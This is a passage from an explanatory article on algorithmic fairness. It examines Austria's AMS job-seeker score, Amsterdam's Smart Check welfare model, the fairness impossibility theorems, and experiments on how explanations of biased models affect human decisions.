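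The formula visibly treats women differently because of their sex. Whether it treats them worse depends on where their probability falls relative to the thresholds. In a logistic regression, a weight of −0.14 multiplies a person's odds by e^(−0.14), or about 0.87. A man with a probability of 66% has odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94. For an otherwise identical woman, the odds are 1.69 and the probability is about 63%. At the upper threshold, the deduction moves her from the group that gets little support to the one that gets the most.

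The same deduction would have the opposite effect at the lower threshold. A weight of −0.14 would reduce a woman's score from 25% to about 22%, so she would drop out of the medium group and lose access to the expensive training. But that threshold uses the two-year criterion, which has a different formula, and the 2018 document does not give that formula's weights.

The document reports that, of the men with full records, 39% were in the high group when they registered and 3% were in the low group. For women the figures were 21% and 5%. That leaves 74% of women and 58% of men in the medium group, where AMS planned to spend the most. On these numbers, women as a whole would have gained access to support, although a somewhat larger share of women than of men would have lost it.

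According to Kayser-Bril, Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, did not deny that the algorithm discriminated. He defended the system partly by saying that AMS had committed half of its resources to women and that women were underrepresented in the low group. Women may have been underrepresented there among all job seekers, but not among those with full records who had just registered, where they made up about 39% of the job seekers and roughly half of the low group. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the policy of equal funding for men and women had recently ended.

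The agency mainly defended the score by saying that it captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If employers are less willing to hire women, a forecast that left this out would overestimate women's chances. This is a good argument about accuracy. It also supports the weight on gender near the upper threshold, where AMS might otherwise have wrongly concluded that a woman needed no help.

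But it doesn't justify what happens at the lower threshold, where a woman whom employers reject out of prejudice gets a lower score as a result and then loses public help because of that score. Allhutter and colleagues object that the system turns discrimination by employers into a personal trait, "employability", that job seekers can do little to change. They can't change their age, for example, and the formula includes nothing about how local companies hire, although the law allows AMS to collect such data.

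### One formula out of 96

The published formula was also a small part of the system. AMS calculated two probabilities, at 12 points in a person's unemployment, for four groups: people with full records, young people, people with a "migration background" and others with gaps in their employment history. That makes 96 models (2 × 12 × 4), of which AMS had released two by October 2019.

According to Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, the real system sorted earlier job seekers into small subgroups that matched on every factor and counted how many in each had found enough work. If 25 out of 50 had, a new job seeker with the same characteristics got a score of 50%. The system did not use the formula to make these forecasts, and Synthesis used regressions only to illustrate how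 much each factor mattered.

Allhutter and colleagues criticize the model for adding up separate deductions for being a woman, being over 50 and being an immigrant, because a person who belongs to all three groups may face problems that the separate deductions miss. This is a fair criticism of the formula, but it doesn't apply to subgroups that match on every factor, since their results are based on what happened to people with exactly that combination.

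The factors allow 81,000 combinations, and about 49,000 of these had no past cases. Synthesis calculated a probability for any combination with at least ten cases, and merged smaller subgroups by dropping factors. In a subgroup of ten, the next person goes into the high group if seven people found work, a score of 70%, but into the medium group if only six did, a score of 60%. Whether one stranger happened to find work a few years earlier could therefore decide how much help she gets. Telling her that seven of the ten people like her found work would be a very clear explanation, but she could do nothing with it.

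### The test on young people in Vienna

To find out who AMAS would have wrongly classified, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, compared its scores with what happened to people. They used data on 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, before AMAS existed. They rebuilt the model for young adults from published weights and tested it on 30% of the sample, about 200 people. The law did not allow AMS to put people this young in the low group, so the model could only assign them to the high or medium group.

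In this model, the weight for women is +0.20, so someone who had read only the famous formula would have got the direction of the effect wrong for young women. The weight for a young woman with care duties is −1.05, which far outweighs the +0.20. Young fathers again lose nothing.

The model misclassified about a third of the people in the test. Most of its errors favored giving help, since the medium group included 85% of those who found work. But half of the people it put in the high group did not find enough work to meet the criterion, whereas Synthesis had reported that 73% of such predictions were right.

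The errors were very uneven between the sexes. Young women in the test found work more often than young men by nine percentage points, but the model put them in the high group more often by 19 points. The results imply that it put about 21% of the women and fewer than 2% of the men in that group. Among people who did not find work, the share wrongly put in the high group (the false positive rate) was also 19 points higher for women, and it must have been close to zero for men.

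In Vienna, the model harmed young women by overestimating their chances of finding work, the opposite of what critics of the −0.14 weight had expected. The critics were right that the system could treat women unfairly, but neither weight shows how. A positive weight for women would have been fair if it had matched their real advantage, and a negative weight could have harmed them by understating their real disadvantage.

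The test covered only about 200 people, with so few in the high group that the comparison between the sexes rests on roughly 20 people. Some participants had received support from AMS, which may have changed whether they found work. A footnote describes the weights as base-10 logarithms, although a logistic regression needs natural ones. This may be only a wording error, but if the weights really are base-10 logarithms, the rebuilt scores are too close to 50%, and the real model would have put more people in the high group.

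Achterhold and colleagues also tried to repair the model. One method adjusted its predictions separately for men and women until the error rates were similar. The gap in false positive rates shrank from 19 points to four, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%. But the overall false positive rate rose from 7% to 11%. The rate for women fell from about 19% to 14%, while the rate for men rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The repair made the model fairer by one definition but left more people without support they needed. The researchers could not tell directly which predictions the method had changed.

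The target may also have been wrong for these women. The model counts 90 days of work within seven months as success. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women may have done better on this measure because they took more short-term jobs. A woman whose job ends after three months counts as someone who needed no help, even if she is unemployed again by the end of the year.

### Who finds work and who benefits from help

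Even a perfect forecast of who finds work would not have been enough for AMS to decide whom to train. The value of a course or a job subsidy is the difference between what happens to people who receive it and what would have happened to them without it. Suppose that 60% of people in the medium group and 30% in the low group have work after a subsidy, but that 55% and 18% would have found work anyway. The subsidy then helped 5 in every 100 people in the medium group and 12 in every 100 in the low group, even though the medium group's employment rate afterwards was twice as high.

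Eppel and colleagues, economists at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, tested AMS's plan in this way. They worked out which group each person unemployed between 2014 and 2017 would have belonged to, then compared people who got support with similar people who did not, following both for up to five years. Two organizations that represent workers, Vienna's Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, paid for the study.

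Subsidies to employers who hired unemployed people and temporary jobs in social enterprises both worked better in the low group than in the medium group. The results for training were more mixed. Courses run for AMS by outside providers raised employment by more percentage points in the medium group, but the low group gained more relative to the employment its members could otherwise expect. Grants towards the cost of other courses helped both groups about equally in percentage points. Eppel and colleagues concluded that moving this support to the medium group would probably not make it more effective.

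They suspect that AMS counted how many people had jobs after receiving support, without asking how many would have had them anyway. People with better job prospects always do better on that measure. The score had the same flaw as the US hospital's, since it predicted what would happen to people when the agency needed to know what its help would change.

The weights for earlier support could mislead a reader in a similar way. Eppel and colleagues found that all four kinds of support they studied raised employment on average. Yet the formula subtracts 0.43 for a past subsidised job and 0.21 for past training, probably because AMS gave support to people who were already struggling. A job seeker who read the explanation as advice would conclude that such support does harm and turn down a course.

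Withdrawing help from the high group is also a problem because, as Achterhold and colleagues note, the forecasts come from a time when advisers were still giving out support. Some people had a 70% chance partly because people like them used to get help, so that figure no longer applies if AMS stops helping them.

### The court case

The legal dispute was about other questions. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021, saying that AMS had no sufficient legal basis for profiling people and that the scores might influence advisers more than the advisers realised. A federal court lifted the ban that December, but Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), sent the case back three years later. By then the European Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about credit scores, that a score can itself be a prohibited automated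 decision if it largely determines what a human does next.

On 1 September 2025 the federal court decided for AMS again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the main reason was that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the system. PPC Land reports that advisers always interviewed people before assessing them, and that AMS had trained them to consider things the score left out, such as motivation, debt and housing. It also reports that the system could not reverse an adviser's correction to a score.

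The court also counted explanations in the agency's favour. Advisers could see detailed reasons for each classification, and every regional office had someone who would check a result that seemed implausible. The court took this as evidence that humans were really making the decisions. AMS had also prepared plain answers to questions job seekers were likely to ask, such as what their "employment history" included.

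Advisers might not have used their freedom to change the computer's classification. Allhutter and colleagues cite a study of a similar system in Poland, where advisers hardly ever did so. They also point out that AMS wanted the score to save time, yet expected advisers to discuss it with each client, name the main factors and justify any change. The court, however, found no sign that advisers would rely on the score too heavily, given their instructions and the agency's checks on them.

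The ruling was about data protection, so it did not settle whether the score discriminated. AMS won because its advisers had discretion, but that might not have helped it in a discrimination case. Barnard had said in 2019 that such discretion "would be no defense" there, because the law forbids discrimination whether or not an adviser could have corrected it.

By the time AMS won its court case, the system no longer existed. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* quotes Kopf as saying the ban had forced the agency to delete everything in the autumn of 2020, destroying work worth about €2.5 million. He does not plan to revive the system, and said that today one would probably use AI instead of regressions.

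### When predictions create their own evidence

AMS intended to update its models with new data, which could have made early mistakes permanent. Suppose 24% of a subgroup found enough work in a bad year. The subgroup falls below the 25% cutoff and loses access to training. With training, 28% would have found enough work the next year, but without it only 22% do. The new data put the subgroup in the low group again, and the forecast looks accurate.

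Allhutter and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. They add that advisers can weaken the loop by departing from the score. Austria's ombudsman board noted that if the forecasts of poor chances kept coming true, the agency's support had evidently not improved those chances. Helping these people successfully would have made the model less accurate.

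Police records can produce a stronger feedback loop, because the police find more crime where they look for it. In a hypothetical city, two districts, Harbour and Station, have the same amount of crime. The city has ten patrols, and each makes ten arrests a month wherever it goes. For historical reasons, six patrols start in Harbour and four in Station. A model predicts which district will have more arrests, and every month the police move one patrol there.

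| Month | Patrols in Harbour | Patrols in Station | Arrests in Harbour | Arrests in Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 10 |

After three moves, Harbour has nine times as many arrests as Station, though its residents commit no more crime. Every month the model has been right, and its explanation, that Harbour had more arrests the month before, has been true. A police chief who reads that explanation may well feel that the extra patrols were justified.

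If the police followed a more cautious rule and divided patrols in proportion to past arrests, Harbour would keep six patrols and 60 arrests for ever. The bias would stop growing, but more data would not remove it. Amsterdam's welfare model also learned from labels that reflected whom officials had chosen to investigate.

In this simple city, the police could discover the mistake by dividing arrests by patrols, which gives ten arrests per patrol in both districts every month. Real patrols differ too much for such a neat result, so a police force would also need evidence that doesn't depend on where it sends its officers, such as surveys asking residents whether they have been victims of crime.

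## When fairness standards conflict: Amsterdam's explainable welfare model

When Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, it tried to learn from other governments' mistakes. As the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts, the Dutch state had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

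In Amsterdam, a caseworker read every welfare application and sent the suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model could take over the caseworker's first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and find a larger share of applications with real errors.

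### One readable curve per factor

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe how it works. The model has a curve for each factor, which gives a number of points for every value the factor can take. To score an applicant, the computer looks up her points on each curve and adds them to a starting value β₀:

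s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here x₁ to x₁₅ are her 15 factors and f₁ to f₁₅ are the curves. The computer turns the sum into a probability with the same formula as Austria's job-seeker score. During training, the computer cycles through the factors many times and corrects one curve slightly at each step, so the order of the factors doesn't matter. It can also add terms for pairs of factors.

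Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting value is −0.3 and an applicant gets +0.4 for her assets, +0.5 for having four addresses on file, −0.2 for her benefit history and nothing for the rest. Her sum is 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60. Smart Check flagged every application with a score above 0.56, so hers would be sent for investigation. An otherwise identical applicant who got only +0.2 for having two addresses would score 0.52 and would not be flagged.

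*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that this explanation is exact. A model that can be explained this way also loses little accuracy. On a standard dataset for predicting income, Nori and colleagues' model ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 92.8% of the time. The figure was 92.2% for XGBoost, a popular method whose models are much harder to read, and 90.7% for logistic regression.

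Smart Check's factors included applicants' assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the public Algorithm Register, lists the kinds of data the model used and the steps that followed a flag: one employee would check it, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

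The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and tested it with the city's help.

### One model, biased against either group

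The first bias tests, in May 2022, went badly. Lighthouse Reports gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, using four measures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate: of all applicants, the share the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share: of all applicants, the share it wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate: of those who did not warrant an investigation, the share it flagged | 43.88% | 25.86% |
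| False discovery rate: of those it flagged, the share who did not warrant an investigation | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures. It flagged more of them, and a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was far more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch one. But the same decisions were biased against Dutch applicants by the fourth measure, because a flag on a Dutch application was more often a mistake.

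Each measure has a reasonable use. An honest applicant cares about the false positive rate because it is her own risk of being flagged. An investigator reviewing flagged files may care more about the false discovery rate. If that rate differs between groups, a flag is stronger evidence against applicants from one group than against those from another.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. When being flagged by a model can hurt people, the choice depends on whose treatment matters most. The tree recommends the false positive share if that is everyone in the group, the false discovery rate if it is the people who are investigated, and the false positive rate if it is the people who should be left alone. The handbook acknowledges that no definition of a fair model is universally accepted.

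Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The city thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The false positive share also has a practical advantage, because it can be calculated without knowing how many faulty applications the model missed.

But wrongly flagging an equal share of all applicants in each group does not give honest people equal protection. In the test data, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants did not warrant an investigation. If the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, matching the Dutch share, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant an investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

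### Why the measures conflict

The 40% and 53% figures follow from the table. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant an investigation. Those who did not warrant an investigation were therefore 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3%, of all non-Dutch applicants. The remaining 59.7% did warrant one, and this share is the base rate. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives a base rate of 47.0%.

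Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how the base rate ties the measures together:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, so it equals one minus the false discovery rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of the applications warranting investigation that the model finds.

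The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, p × N warrant an investigation, and the model flags TPR × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1−p) × N people who do not warrant an investigation gives the false positive rate.

| Term | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1−p) | 1.48 | 0.89 |
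| (1−PPV)/PPV | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| TPR | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| FPR (product) | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Suppose the city had made PPV and TPR equal for the two groups. The last two factors would then be the same, and the false positive rates would differ by the ratio of 1.48 to 0.89. Honest non-Dutch applicants would be about 1.67 times as likely to be flagged. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no wrong flags at all, which makes the middle factor zero. (A model that flags nobody also has equal error rates, but it is useless.)

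Chouldechova developed this argument to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and the different reoffending rates explain how. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score whose high ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

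Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They consider three conditions:

1. Among people in either group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the predicted property. This is called calibration.
2. People who have the property get the same average score, x, in both groups.
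3. People who do not have it get the same average score, y, in both groups.

Calibration implies a group's average score equals its base rate, so p·x + (1−p)·y = p. Rearranging gives (1−p)·y = p·(1−x). If the two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when x = 1 and y = 0. Everyone with the property then scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

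The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies equally to an explainable model, an opaque one and a human caseworker who writes down probabilities. Nobody could have found a way around the conflict between the fairness standards by reading Smart Check's curves.

### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems show that some gap must remain, but a developer can still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

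The city could, for example, have discarded half of the first model's flags at random. This would have halved the gaps in the flag rate, the false positive share and the false positive rate without changing the false discovery rates. But the city would also have found only half as many faulty applications, so this would not have been a good policy.

A more accurate model could narrow every gap. About 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applications and 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applications warranted investigation. Suppose a new model found 400 of those 597 and 315 of those 470, and wrongly flagged 80 non-Dutch and 70 Dutch applications.

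| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 9.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 6.6 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.5 |

The trade-off is much harder to avoid when a developer cannot improve the predictions but still wants equal error rates. If the model found 50% of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest, the false discovery rate would be 29% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch ones. That gap is nearly twice the first model's.

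### Real differences or doubtful labels

One defence of the first model is that it flagged more non-Dutch applicants because more of their applications contained serious errors. Someone who has recently moved between countries, for instance, may have more complicated paperwork. The city accepts in its handbook that base rates may differ between groups, and warns that forcing equal flag rates can mean treating otherwise similar people differently. If the base rates of 60% and 47% are real, an accurate model should produce some of the gap in flag rates.

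The labels are a weak basis for this defence. Lighthouse Reports notes that caseworkers may have been more likely to wrongly label a non-Dutch person's application as investigation-worthy. A fairly small bias of this kind would change the results. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the first model flagged about 530, and 177 of these flags were wrong according to the labels. If one in ten of the other 353 was also wrong, the true false discovery rate was 40%, slightly above the Dutch rate. All four measures would then show bias against non-Dutch applicants.

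Like the arrest figures in Harbour and Station, the base rates may reflect where officials chose to look. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of the city's welfare population, while more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 100 applications in each group contain serious errors. Caseworkers investigate 100 non-Dutch applicants and find 60 of these errors. They are quicker to suspect Dutch applicants, so they investigate 128 of them and also find 60. The base rate among the people investigated is 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, although both groups make errors equally often.

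In its own comparison, the city found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, which fits this second account better than the first. This means that nobody could determine the groups' true base rates from the records, but it doesn't prove that those rates were equal.

The handbook's decision tree includes the question "Do you trust the labels?" Someone who answers no should not choose a measure based on errors, because every such measure relies on the labels being correct. The alternative in the tree is to check whether the decision would change if the applicant belonged to another group. Amsterdam had doubts about its labels but still chose an error-based measure.

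### Reweighting the past

The city then tried to remove the bias by reweighting its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities and 100 with non-Western ones, and that 40 of the first group and 60 of the second have the label "investigation-worthy". The developer could use these weights:

| Past case | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
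|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group is worth investigating, so a factor that only indicates nationality does not improve the model's predictions during training. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions, which required knowing people's nationality even though the model never used it. The new model was as readable as the old one, but its curves now also depended on the choice of weights, which a reader could not see from the curves.

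The first model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. Reweighting nearly closed this gap, which was the city's chosen measure of fairness. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as one would expect from the theorems.

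The first model had also been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and the city did not try to correct this. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city later said its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes biases harder to detect.

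### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The biases reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The model also did not achieve its main purpose of reducing the number of investigations. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to be faulty.

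Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because cases that warranted investigation were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.27. If half of the training cases warranted investigation but only 7% of new applications did, those odds would need to be multiplied by 7/93, other things being equal. An applicant at the threshold would then have about a 9% chance of warranting investigation. The true share among new applicants is uncertain, but the example shows how a model with accurate curves can still give badly inflated scores.

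A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have fixed the new biases, whose cause nobody has established. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data, and some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. Larger error rates would make chance a less likely explanation.

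Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about one more year to test and refine it. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

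### What openness achieved

Amsterdam's openness allowed outsiders to scrutinize its model. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once. The newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. It had also learned that Rotterdam had never run its code for testing whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still comparatively rare.

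Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists found the bias against parents this way. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

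The readable curves let outsiders see how the model would score a particular applicant, but the evidence of bias came from counting outcomes, as in the pymetrics study, and not from the curves. Amsterdam's results were probably the most valuable thing it disclosed. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which governments rarely do before replacing people with a model, and it was willing to end the project when the results were bad.

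Publishing the result of a fairness test also did not ensure that it stayed true. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still presents this more equal treatment as an advantage.

Openness also could not settle which standard to use. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that developers should use fairness measures as diagnostics that may reveal discrimination in the whole process, never as constraints to satisfy. He thinks how strongly to correct a disparity is a question of values that people have to debate politically. In Amsterdam, that debate came late. City council member Elisabeth IJmker learned about Smart Check only in the month the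 pilot was due to launch, after officials had worked on it for years.

Some objections would have remained even if every fairness measure had been equal. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age from the model and use fewer factors, but still wanted the experiment to end. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

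Stopping the pilot did not end discrimination in Amsterdam's welfare checks. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, and it had found in its own analysis that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of the objections to the model also apply to the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

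## What people do when a biased system explains itself

Amsterdam planned for city employees to check each of Smart Check's flags, just as Austria's advisers could override a job seeker's score. Many organisations keep a person in charge in this way and hope explanations will make that person a better safeguard. For example, someone who sees that a model took points off because a job seeker is a woman can add them back.

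Suppose a model advises a loan officer on 100 men and 100 women, and 60 people in each group would repay. The model recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. All of them would repay, so its only mistake is to turn down 20 good borrowers, all women. For an explanation to help these women, four things have to happen:

1. The officer notices that the model counts their sex against them.
2. She thinks this is wrong, and doesn't take it for a useful fact about borrowers.
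3. She finds the 20 good borrowers among the 60 women the model rejected. If she approves 20 of the 60 at random, only about seven will repay and 13 will default.
4. Her decisions as a whole are fairer than they would have been without the explanation, even counting the cases where it persuaded her to agree with the model.

### Bias by sex and bias by college

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested this with about 14,000 real loans from the American lending website Prosper. They assigned each borrower an invented sex so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. A model trained on these data learned to predict late payment for women. For another model, the researchers replaced sex with an invented college. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, so this model could rate women lower without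 being given anyone's sex.

The researchers analysed answers from 350 people in the United States. Each person judged 20 loan applicants in two rounds of ten, and saw the model's prediction and a few facts about each application, such as the size of the loan and the applicant's occupation. Some people also saw the applicant's sex, and others saw the applicant's college. Of the 350 people, 206 were also shown an explanation, a bar chart of how far each fact had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The bars were accurate because they came directly from the model's weights, but they covered only some of its factors.

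In each round, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness as the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men, which they call parity. The model's own parity was 0.67.

Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. About half of the people who saw colleges also got a chart showing which colleges women mostly attended. The rest were told only that a model can discriminate through such factors, with postcodes and race as the example. One condition therefore showed sex and two showed colleges. Each was run with and without explanations, which made six groups of 45 to 69 people.

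The table gives the average changes in parity and in people's ratings of the model's fairness, on a scale from one to five. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Change | Rating, sex shown | Parity, sex shown | Rating, college shown | Parity, college shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
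| Disclosing the bias and the college link, without explanations | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, with explanations | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |

Explanations helped people notice the bias only when the chart named sex. In that case, the share of people who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model also rose by 33 percentage points. When the chart named a college, people thought the model was about equally fair whether or not they saw explanations.

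Yet explanations made decisions less equal in both cases. The approval rate for women fell by 13 percentage points when the charts showed sex and by seven points when they showed colleges, while the rate for men hardly changed. People who saw sex in the charts rated the model as much less fair but followed its bias more closely.

Their written reasons suggest how this happened. Some people tried to ignore sex. Others accepted the model's rating of a college, and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". One person agreed that a woman would pay late because she seemed to have more negatives than positives. Without the bar for sex, the positives would have outweighed the negatives. The chart showed this person the bias, but also made it easy to reach a verdict by adding up the bars.

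People partly corrected the model. In every group, their decisions were more equal than its predictions, but explanations made the correction smaller.

### Telling people about the bias

Among people who saw applicants' colleges and the model's explanations, disclosing the model's bias improved parity much more than the explanations alone did. Parity rose by 0.10 when people learned that the model was biased, and by 0.16 when they also learned which colleges women attended. Their approval rate for women rose by seven to ten percentage points, while their approval rate for men stayed about the same.

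Adding disclosures to the explanations mostly just reversed the harm that the explanations had done. Goyal and colleagues compared people who had both explanations and disclosures with people who had neither. The differences in parity ranged from −0.03 to +0.03, and none was significant. People who had both were more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions were no more equal.

Disclosure without explanations might be a better choice, though the study can't settle this. Disclosure alone raised parity by 0.04 to 0.09, and none of these increases was significant. But the groups were small and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the results are compatible with a useful improvement of 0.10. Everyone received some disclosure before the second round, so no group shows how much people would have changed through practice alone.

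Even well-informed people found the bias hard to correct. Some could not remember which colleges were for women. One person, who had learned of the bias but not seen the chart of colleges, suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to recognise discrimination from the bars. Others acknowledged the bias but gave a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreement with the model. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

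Someone who knows enough to write such a disclosure could often fix the model instead. Goyal and colleagues accept this, but note that a company may have access to a model only through its supplier and be unable to change it.

### When the bias looks like good advice

The researchers had constructed this study's data so that women repaid less often, so the person who thought the AI had a good reason was right in that sense. Explanations therefore made people's decisions slightly more accurate, by four percentage points when they saw borrowers' sex and by two when they saw borrowers' colleges. People who only wanted to predict repayment had some reason to follow the model, even if they thought it unfair.

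The same conflict arises, with money at stake, in an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*. Their 459 participants acted as travel agents and bid for rooms in New York on behalf of clients. An agent whose bid met or exceeded the host's secret asking price earned half of what was left of the client's budget. If the budget was $200 and the host would accept $130, a bid of $130 earned $35, a bid of $160 earned $20, and a bid below $130 earned nothing.

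Participants saw each host's race, and all but a control group also saw an AI model's estimate of the asking price. One model was strongly biased against Black hosts and another only slightly. Some participants also got an explanation based on SHAP, which coloured each feature of the listing red if it had raised the estimate and blue if it had lowered it. With the strongly biased model, the colours showed that being Black lowered the estimate considerably.

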